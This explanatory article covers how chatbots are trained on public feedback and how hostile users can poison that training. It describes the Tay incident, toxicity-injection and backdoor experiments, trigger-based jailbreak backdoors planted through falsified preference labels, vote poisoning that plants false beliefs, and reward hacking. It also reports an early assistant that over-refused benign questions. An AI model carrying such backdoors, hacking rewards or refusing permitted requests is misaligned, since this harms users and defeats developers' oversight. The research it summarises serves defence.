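# Training chatbots on conversations and feedback from the public, including hostile users

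## How chatbots learn from preferences, and what the public supplies

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. The model learns grammar, facts and a wide range of styles, but no particular tendency to answer a question rather than follow it with more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further on human judgments of better and worse answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge responses and the developer trains the model to produce responses that score well on a measure learned from those judgments.

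In early systems, paid workers judged the chatbot's responses. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT alone had 700 million users by August 2025. Developers now also use what chatbot users type, what they click and whether they come back. This data is cheap to collect and reflects real use, but it can come from anyone, including people who are testing the system, abusing it or trying to make it worse for others. How much harm they can do depends on what data the developer takes from them and the stage of training at which it is used.

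### The training pipeline

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide RLHF into supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to sample prompts (what a user types), and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. This works, but good answers are slow to write, and picking the better of two answers is often easier than writing one.

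Reward modelling takes advantage of that. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to the same prompt and a person picks one. From a large collection of such picks the developer trains a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. The link between the numbers and the picks is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between pairs. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

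P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Training then consists of making the observed picks as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

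loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point below, the loss is 1.31, and the training step moves the two scores toward the order the person gave. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every response to a prompt changes nothing, and a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to another response's reward. The formula also doesn't account for who made the choice, so a malicious judgment counts as much as a careful one unless the developer removes or down-weights one of them beforehand.

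In the reinforcement learning stage no human takes part. The chatbot model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy, receives prompts and writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left to itself this goes wrong. The reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it learned from, and an unrestrained policy can drift into strange territory where the scores are high for no good reason. This is reward hacking: raising the score without delivering what the score was meant to measure. The policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, known as the reference. The policy maximises the average of

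r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to that response and π_ref(y | x) the probability that the reference gives to it. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. The developer sets β. If the policy has made some response ten times as likely as it was under the reference, the penalty is β × 2.3, and the response must earn at least that much extra reward to be worth it. The penalty limits how far any set of judgments can move the chatbot, but it restrains an honest lesson as much as a corrupt one.

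Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on each pair of responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model.

### InstructGPT: customers wrote prompts, contractors judged

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues ran the full pipeline on OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. The work was divided unusually clearly between the public and the paid staff.

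Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. OpenAI told them in a recurring notice that it could train on their data. The team left out data from customers' live products, which call the model through an interface known as the API. At first, the labellers had to write prompts themselves, because people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which was not good at following them.

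The customers supplied only prompts. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, supplied everything else. They wrote demonstrations for the fine-tuning stage, which used about 13,000 training prompts. For the reward model, which used 33,000, they ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and no human labels.

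Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. That share fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples to help it follow instructions. Labellers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 when the InstructGPT model was less than a hundredth the size. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

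The preferences came from labellers who had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted, a gap that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. Any two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and a reward model trained on some labellers' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time. More than a quarter of the comparisons could therefore have gone the other way with a different, equally conscientious labeller, and any method for spotting bad-faith labels has to distinguish them from this ordinary disagreement. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did. This is some evidence that the model had not overfitted to 40 people's tastes, though the new group came from the same vendors and did not include the customers.

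### What the public can supply

InstructGPT used prompts from the public. Users can also supply judgments and whole conversations, and training uses each of these differently.

Prompts determine which situations the model practises on. If a tenth of the prompts are requests for poems, roughly a tenth of the reinforcement learning goes into poems. Judgments determine which response the training favours. They can be explicit (a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, an emoji, a vote between two answers) or implicit, where the developer infers approval from behaviour such as continuing the conversation or returning the next day. Implicit feedback is harder to interpret, but it covers all users, whereas explicit feedback comes only from those who bother to click.

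A whole conversation contains prompts in their natural context, the chatbot's mistakes, and often the user's explicit reaction to them. A developer can extract the user's judgments from it ("no, I meant the other Springfield" is a complaint about the previous reply), have labellers rewrite the chatbot's worst replies, or train the model to imitate parts of the conversation. Imitation is the riskiest use because it can train the model to reproduce abusive text.

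Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, studied which kinds of feedback are worth collecting. At Meta AI, crowdworkers each chose a task, such as finding hypoallergenic dog breeds, and worked through it with an internet-connected chatbot. They marked each reply good or bad. If a reply was bad, they described what was wrong and said whether the bot should have searched for something else, paid more attention to the search results, or simply answered better. They then supplied a better query, the relevant passage or a better reply. The team collected more than 14,000 of these dialogues.

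Feedback that identified the specific fault helped more than good/bad marks or free-text comments, though these also improved the bots. Combining fault-specific corrections with good/bad marks gave the best results. Corrections to models with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) even improved one with 175 billion. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn from deployment, but the feedback came from paid workers following instructions at every turn. A member of the public who dislikes an answer will usually leave or, at best, press thumbs-down, and the developer can't tell from that whether the problem was the facts, the tone or a refusal.

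### Users who help, and users who don't

Organic users, meaning people who use a chatbot for their own purposes, differ in how much their data can be trusted. Engaged users have a real task and react honestly to the result. Careless users click at random, hit the wrong button, or vote for the longer answer without reading either. Probing users type outrageous things to find the chatbot's limits, but may label the results fairly. Malicious users want to make the model worse. The same person can be all four in one week, so developers do better to classify conversations and votes than to classify people. Meta's researchers set out to measure how common hostile users are with the public demo behind BlenderBot 3x.

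A hostile user can change which situations appear in a training set. Someone who sends hundreds of attempts to extract racist jokes increases the share of the training data devoted to them, even if every label is correct. This can be useful, because companies pay for red teaming, the deliberate effort to make a model misbehave so that they can fix the failures, and a hostile user provides similar attempts for free. But a model trained mainly on attacks may start to decline harmless requests that resemble them.

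Hostile users can also falsify the labels, giving a thumbs-up to a slur and a thumbs-down to a polite refusal. Suppose 90% of honest users prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, with enough votes, the reward model will score A higher by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2 points. If a tenth of the voters deliberately report the opposite of what they think, A's share of the votes drops to 82% and the gap shrinks to 1.5 points, but the reward model still ranks the two responses correctly.

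On a topic that ordinary users rarely raise, hostile users might cast six votes in every ten. A's share is then 0.4 × 90% plus 0.6 × 10%, or 42%, so the reward model learns to score B higher. Hostile users could be a tiny share of the whole platform in both examples, because the result depends on their share of the labels on that topic. They can raise that share by talking about the topic a lot, which combines the two kinds of interference.

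Customers could not submit false labels to InstructGPT, because contractors did all the judging. Customers could still influence the mix of prompts, but only to a limited extent, because the team removed near-duplicates and took no more than 200 prompts from any one user ID. Ouyang and colleagues do not describe the cap as a defence against abuse, but it does limit an abuser who has only one account. A system that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public is exposed to both false labels and a skewed mix of prompts, and it needs some other way to tell good votes from bad.

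### Telling whether the new version is better

The 85% for InstructGPT is a win rate: the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer one model's response to another's. A win rate always depends on the opponent, as the drop to 71% against a better-prompted GPT-3 shows. To put many models on one scale, developers often convert win rates into Elo points, a system borrowed from chess. If a model wins with probability p, its lead is

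difference = 400 × log10( p / (1 − p) )

A model that wins 64% of comparisons has odds of 0.64 / 0.36, or 1.78 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and multiplying that by 400 gives a lead of 100 Elo points. At 50% the lead is zero. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 converts to a lead of about 300 points, and its 71% over GPT-3 with a few examples in the prompt converts to about 155. If the scale holds, those examples closed roughly half the gap. Elo is the Bradley-Terry curve in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. Every weakness of the win rate carries over to the Elo figure, including how ties are treated and which prompts are chosen. Both matter when reading a figure like the 64.78% for xAI's Grok 4.1.

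A pairwise comparison shows which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good. An absolute rating scores each response on its own, so it can show that a model has become good enough, or that it is still poor even though it beats its predecessor. InstructGPT's labellers also scored quality from 1 to 7, and Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers gave each finished task a mark out of 5. But one person may give a 5 where another gives a 3, and standards drift. Xu and colleagues' workers marked about 52% of bot replies as good in the first round of training data and about 56% in the second, after retraining. The rise may reflect a better bot, but the tasks were not identical in the two rounds, and people may have come to expect more or less of the bot in between.

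An A/B test compares two versions of a chatbot by how users behave, without asking for their opinions. The developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version, then compares how long the two groups talk, how often they press thumbs-down, and how many return. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in their share of trolls, so a difference in behaviour beyond chance is an effect of the version. But that difference may not show which version is better for users. A longer conversation may mean that someone is enjoying it or that they are having to repeat a question, and a model that flatters its users could increase return visits without benefiting them.

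### What companies say about training on consumer chats

How much of this material reaches training depends partly on company policy. King and colleagues, at Stanford, read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. After accounting for a change Anthropic announced that August, they concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the interface of its Nova chatbot. The comparison did not include xAI. Business customers' data is usually excluded unless they choose to share it.

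As of late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still described broadly this arrangement for consumers. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says ChatGPT improves by training on users' conversations unless they opt out, and its *What if I want to keep my history on* says sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says a setting called Keep Activity controls whether chats are used for training. In March 2025, Google described that setting's predecessor as on by default for adults.

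Anthropic's policy is hard to classify as opt-in or opt-out. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had to choose a training setting after 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude, and the company presents training as something users allow. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reads the same terms as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because they permit training unless the user disables the setting. King and colleagues read them the same way. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, since users have a choice and the written terms favour training.

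| Company | How consumers can keep chats out of training | Retention | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Settings switch or privacy portal; temporary chats | Deleted chats go within 30 days, with exceptions for de-identified data and for security or legal needs | OpenAI, December 2026 |
| Google | Keep Activity off; temporary chats | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that humans have reviewed; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Google, August 2026 |
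| Anthropic | Privacy setting; incognito chats | Up to 5 years with training allowed, otherwise 30 days | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Microsoft | Opt-out; no training on signed-in under-18s or on the contents of uploaded files | Not indefinite | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Meta | No clear route | As long as Meta needs the data | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Amazon | None specified | Indefinite | King and colleagues, May 2025 |

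Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* explains that opting out does not remove a user's data from models the company has already trained or from training runs already under way.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make another exception to their training opt-outs when a user sends feedback. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of that user's chats. When a user rates one of Claude's replies, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, and may train on it after separating it from the user's identity. Someone who wants to feed a model false labels can therefore use the feedback button under any privacy setting.

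Anthropic may use chats that its systems flag for safety review to train the models its Safeguards team uses to detect violations, regardless of the user's training setting. A hostile conversation with Claude may therefore be used to train a detection model but not Claude itself.

The companies give much less detail about which stage of training the chats enter. In these help pages, OpenAI and Anthropic say they use chats to train and improve their models. Google gives more detail about one part of the process, saying that human reviewers read a subset of chats, assess whether Gemini's responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. This is close to InstructGPT's arrangement, in which trained people wrote answers to prompts from the public.

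## Users who try to corrupt the training: Microsoft's Tay and later experiments

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posed as a young American woman on Twitter, where anyone could talk to it. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit had built it, Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). According to TechRepublic, Tay gained more than 50,000 followers and posted nearly 100,000 tweets in less than 24 hours. Some tweets praised Hitler and others attacked feminists. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day, and people still cite it as the standard warning about letting the public train a chatbot.

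### How Tay went wrong

Microsoft gave more than one explanation for Tay's tweets. An early e-mailed statement, which Snopes (2016) reproduced, attributed them to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". On 24 March a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and said Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and it tweeted about drugs.

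Microsoft intended Tay to adapt to its users. According to Tay's website, quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. IFLScience reports that Tay also had a command that made it repeat whatever a user typed, and that it had no filter for bigotry. Trolls used the command to dictate tweets, which Tay could repeat without having learned anything.

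In the usual account, repeated abuse skewed Tay's dataset, and Tay then began abusing innocent users unprompted. PromptRiskDB carries a case study with this version from MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems. It is possible, since an account in the AI Incident Database says Microsoft first trained Tay on anonymised public data and material from comedians, and planned for it to pick up further patterns from its conversations. But an offensive tweet that nobody dictated could also have come from the original public data. MIT Technology Review (2016) objected to the word "learning", and described the process as recording, slicing and reassembling users' text. Microsoft had published no details of the model, so a commentator on the technical blog Smerity could only guess that it was a neural network that read the preceding tweets and wrote a reply word by word.

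If Tay learned from trolls, it did so by imitating their text. It did not use RLHF, which researchers first proposed the year after Tay's release, and none of these accounts mentions a reward model or users rating replies.

### Retraining a chatbot on poisoned conversations

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, built a chatbot that learns the way Tay is widely supposed to have learned. The developer periodically trains it on its recent conversations with users. Each training example uses a user's message as the response to imitate and the few turns before it as context, so abusive messages become responses that the bot is trained to imitate. The bot's own messages are never used as the response, because training on them would reinforce its mistakes.

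The team at Virginia Tech attacked two bots: one they built from BART, a small language model, and a 400-million-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, and an automated agent played the troll, inserting toxic messages into 1% to 40% of the conversations. Each bot had 24,000 conversations of ten turns, and the team repeated the training five times on random halves of the data. In each trial, they sent the retrained bot 1,000 ordinary messages and 1,000 abusive ones and counted the toxic replies.

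The agent's abusive messages came from a dataset of toxic tweets, a chatbot trained to be toxic, or a general language model prompted to be rude. The table gives the most damaging source in each case.

| Conversations poisoned | BART bot, ordinary message | BART bot, abusive message | BlenderBot, ordinary message | BlenderBot, abusive message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
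| 1% | 0.1% | 13.8% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 31.8% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 43.2% |

When 1% of conversations were poisoned, the BART bot replied with abuse to about one in seven abusive messages, but a polite user would almost never notice a difference. A developer who tested only with polite messages would approve the bot. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the program that counted toxic replies missed about a third of the toxic text in its own test.

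BlenderBot held up better against ordinary messages. Weeks and colleagues suspect this is because its developers trained it on conversations chosen for traits such as empathy, but other differences between the two bots could also explain the result.

Researchers also tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. With 10% of conversations poisoned, the BART bot gave a toxic reply to 75% of otherwise innocent messages containing the trigger. Varied abuse had little effect on BlenderBot, but when the abuse was more repetitive and 30% of conversations were poisoned, it gave toxic replies 99.5% of the time. Repetition makes such an attack easier for a developer to spot.

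The defences all depended on a toxicity classifier, a program that labels text as toxic or not. At the 30% poisoning rate, removing flagged examples before training cut the BART bot's rate of toxic replies to abusive messages from 60.5% to 5.9%. When the attacker reworded the abuse to get past classifiers, without access to the defender's, the rate rose to 36.7%. Filtering the bot's replies as well as its training data lowered that to 18.2%. Perspective API, a commercial filter, caught only 17% of the injected abuse at its recommended setting, so the team had to make it stricter.

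It is unclear how much of this carries over to a large company. The poisoning rates in the experiment are high. On a service with 700 million users, 1% of conversations is about as many as 7 million average users have, though the poisoned share might be higher at a company that trains on a small selection of chats. Weeks and colleagues also did not model user accounts, so they could not test filtering trolls by their history, which Meta's researchers tried with BlenderBot 3x. Finally, the bot in the experiment learns to imitate raw user messages. OpenAI and Anthropic do not say whether they train this way, and Google's human reviewers are unlikely to suggest an insult as a better response.

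### False labels in preference data

In RLHF the chatbot learns from people's judgments of responses rather than by imitating users, so a saboteur has to corrupt those judgments. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests containing a secret trigger and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The aim is for the chatbot to behave well until someone uses the trigger, then comply with any request. They altered part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons judged for harmlessness, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the result.

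The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before poisoning, the 7-billion-parameter version scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs. After the researchers falsified 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, that share fell to 42.5% for prompts with the trigger. With 5% falsified, it fell to 28%, so the model scored the harmful response higher in most cases. On prompts without the trigger, its accuracy stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the poisoning.

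Corrupting the policy took about ten times as much false data as corrupting the reward model. The backdoor appeared in the finished chatbot only when the researchers had falsified about 5% of the data, roughly 2,100 comparisons. The attacker cannot write or label the chatbot's responses during reinforcement learning, so the policy has to produce harmful responses by chance and receive the corrupted reward for them often enough to change. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some false labels because it already has to handle disagreement among honest annotators. Falsifying 3% of the data was enough when the attack covered a single topic, or when reinforcement learning went over the prompts twice, though the backdoor was then weaker.

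Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5% of the data may be impractical, and several of their choices favoured the attacker. The same person wrote the prompt and judged the responses, nobody checked the labels, and the reinforcement learning stage reused the poisoned prompts. InstructGPT would have blocked this attack because customers wrote prompts and contractors judged the responses. A thumbs-up button lets one person do both, and Rando and Tramèr warn that automatically using feedback from millions of untrusted users could make bad labels harder to catch.

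The 5% figure may be too low for an attacker who can only falsify labels. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning, and they wrote that the attack works without this. But Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested the stages separately on newer models and found that falsifying 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect when the fine-tuning data was clean. DPO was much easier to corrupt. Falsifying 2% of the pairs was enough to make the model comply with every triggered request in the test.

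### One user's votes

Members of the public have less power than Rando and Tramèr's annotator, because they see whatever the chatbot writes and can only approve or disapprove. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one such user could still change the model for everyone. Their attacker gets the chatbot to make a false statement some of the time and approves it each time. The researchers mixed this feedback with ordinary preference data and trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, mostly with KTO, a method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down marks instead of comparisons between two responses.

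With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. In a larger run, with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still gave the false financial answer 73% of the time. One determined person could cast 200 votes, and even the cap of 200 prompts per user that OpenAI applied for InstructGPT would have allowed that many.

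The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At these volumes, it did not repeat the invented animal or the false news. When the researchers raised the poisoned share to half of 10,000 examples, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits were the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to overturn what it knows.

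The effect also depended on the training method. Under DPO, the false claim about the animal appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's 65%. They also confirmed that a far stronger model, GPT-5, could be induced to produce the false statements, but they could not train it on the votes. Commercial systems may screen feedback in ways that outsiders can't see. The study therefore shows that votes alone can plant a false belief in a small model whose developer accepts every vote, but not whether they would do so in a production chatbot.

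### Do honest users dilute the attack?

Honest users vastly outnumber saboteurs, which helps protect a chatbot against broad attacks. Poisoning 1% of conversations, for example, barely changed how Weeks and colleagues' bots treated polite users. Having an honest majority helps less on topics that honest users rarely raise, because people who vote on recipes do nothing to correct a lie about an animal they have never heard of.

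Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested on a large scale whether more clean text weakens the effect of poisoned documents. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size, though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, while 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The team also fine-tuned a finished chatbot model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again made little difference.

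Souly and colleagues did not test RLHF, and Rando and Tramèr's results suggest the opposite. Training twice on data with 3% poison gave a weaker backdoor than training once on data with 5% poison, which they took as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the count. But they never held the number of false labels fixed while adding honest ones, so their experiment can't settle the question. Large numbers of votes also protect public leaderboards less than one might expect. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million can change the top rankings.

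Adding clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. These poisoned lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

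Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The name and the number task always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either, and it favours the task because the task is much the larger part of the example. Clean lists show that the task alone does not go with German, which leaves the name. They put this into a simple formula for L, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out:

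L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%. Adding unrelated clean examples instead (q = 0) leaves L at 3%, however many are added.

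This finding comes from supervised fine-tuning of small models on data that the researchers constructed, and it does not show that honest thumbs-up votes strengthen dishonest ones. The effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the trigger, and in the German experiment general instruction data could not replace the matched lists. The finding matters for auditing because a developer might train a test model on a suspicious batch of conversations, find no harm, and then mix the batch with thousands of similar conversations from ordinary users, which could supply the contrast missing from the test.

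Clean data gives better protection when it comes later in training and the developer can trust it. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning by corrupting 2% of the examples that taught the model to refuse. The backdoor worked on more than 90% of requests containing the trigger. Subsequent training on clean preference data, with either DPO or PPO, reduced that rate to nearly zero. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) likewise found that mixing in clean data can weaken an attack if the defender has enough trusted data. A company that draws both its fine-tuning examples and its preference data from the same public chats may not have a training stage that uses clean data.

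The backdoor returned when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both training stages. Falsifying 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 23 of 4,500) and 1% of the DPO pairs made the attack succeed every time. Neither amount achieved this alone, so testing each stage separately would have missed the danger. With PPO, the larger models retained the backdoor if both the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data were corrupt, but the smallest model did not.

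Work on defences for the preference stage has focused on accidental errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists many methods that make training on a fixed set of preferences robust to random noise, but an attacker does not flip labels at random. The paper also cites a 2026 attack that misleads training by flipping the labels on a small, carefully chosen subset of the pairs. A member of the public can't choose which labels to flip in a company's finished dataset, so that threat comes from an insider or a data supplier.

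Developers can also avoid false votes by replacing votes with a fixed rule. Some reinforcement learning, for example, scores a response by whether the final answer to a sum is correct. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves saboteurs no preference labels to falsify. The method works only where a rule can identify a good answer, so it can't measure whether people liked the tone of a reply or found the advice useful.

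## Anthropic's 2022 assistant, trained on a mix of red-team and helpfulness data

Unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, Anthropic had the same paid workers write the prompts and judge the responses, and it asked some of them to attack the model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting assistant, which learned partly from hostile conversations that the workers labelled honestly. The attacks still made it evasive, largely because of how the workers chose between responses.

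### Two tasks with opposite instructions

At each turn of a conversation, the worker picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from it. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with a text-based job, such as editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the red-team task, they tried to get the model to use toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

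Anthropic then trained a reward model, which it calls a preference model, on both sets of picks. In the red-team pairs, the worker's pick counts as the rejected response, so the model learns to score the less harmful response higher.

The data came in three tranches, mostly from models with 52 billion parameters.

| Tranche | Models the workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
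|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An initial model, fine-tuned to act as if it had just read examples of good conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The initial model, with a preference model selecting its best responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses, usually 16, and the worker sees only those the preference model scores highest. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so the collection contains roughly 40,000 conversations.

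Red-team data makes up almost half of the base tranche, 4% of the second and none of the third. The assistant therefore learned about harm almost entirely from attacks on Anthropic's earliest model, while its helpfulness data came from steadily better models.

Anthropic did little to check the labels. Early on, about 20 workers accounted for roughly 80% of the data, and the team vetted them by reading their side of the conversations, assuming that people who write well also judge well. Anthropic's researchers later found they agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons. The team also tried having workers review one another, but those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A developer who filters public votes by agreement could likewise discard contributors who raise difficult topics.

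### What picking the worse response teaches

Suppose a worker asks for help robbing a bank, and one response declines while the other suggests a disguise. The worker picks the disguise, so the model then continues a conversation in which it has already agreed to help. Both of its next responses may well be harmful, and the worker again picks the worse one. Bai and colleagues describe their red-team conversations as going "down" in desirability and their helpfulness conversations as going "up". They chose this design so that attackers could fully explore the model's bad behaviour.

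The preference model learns from such pairs what to avoid. The pairs rarely include a good reply to a hostile user, especially after the first turn, so the model has little chance to learn what one looks like. A flat "I can't answer that" is enough for a high score, and the policy only has to recognise that a request is harmful to produce it. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining what was wrong with the request and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it.

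Many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The preference model's scores helped explain why. On red-team prompts held back from training, the policy's responses scored near the top of the range in the preference model's own data, so the scores had little room to rise. On helpfulness prompts, its scores were in the normal range. Training had gone too far on avoiding harm and not far enough on being useful.

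The team partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, but the final model still dodged some questions. Asked "How do I poison my girlfriend?", it apologised that it was just an automated assistant and could not provide that information. Google's LaMDA chatbot had answered the same prompt by telling the user not to poison her and asking what the problem was. Anthropic's assistant also declined to say who the most beautiful person is. This was a mild case of false refusal, which recurs in the models that the research institute Ai2 trained on public chat logs.

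Bai and colleagues recommended that others have workers pick the better response, even when the workers are attacking the model. When Anthropic tried this early in the project, some workers found it confusing to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful response, and they often made mistakes. So although this instruction produces better conversations to learn from, it may also lead to more incorrect labels.

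### How the mix of data changed the result

To measure the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each and varied the red-team share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful response, and the one trained only on red-team data did much worse than chance at identifying the more helpful response. This may be because a response that does what the user asked tends to win in the helpfulness data and lose in the red-team data.

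A single preference model trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data could learn to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness. Larger models did this better, and their accuracy depended less on the exact proportions. Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model may first identify the kind of request and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models are better at the first step.

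They also tried keeping all the data and changing how much the red-team comparisons counted:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × red-team loss

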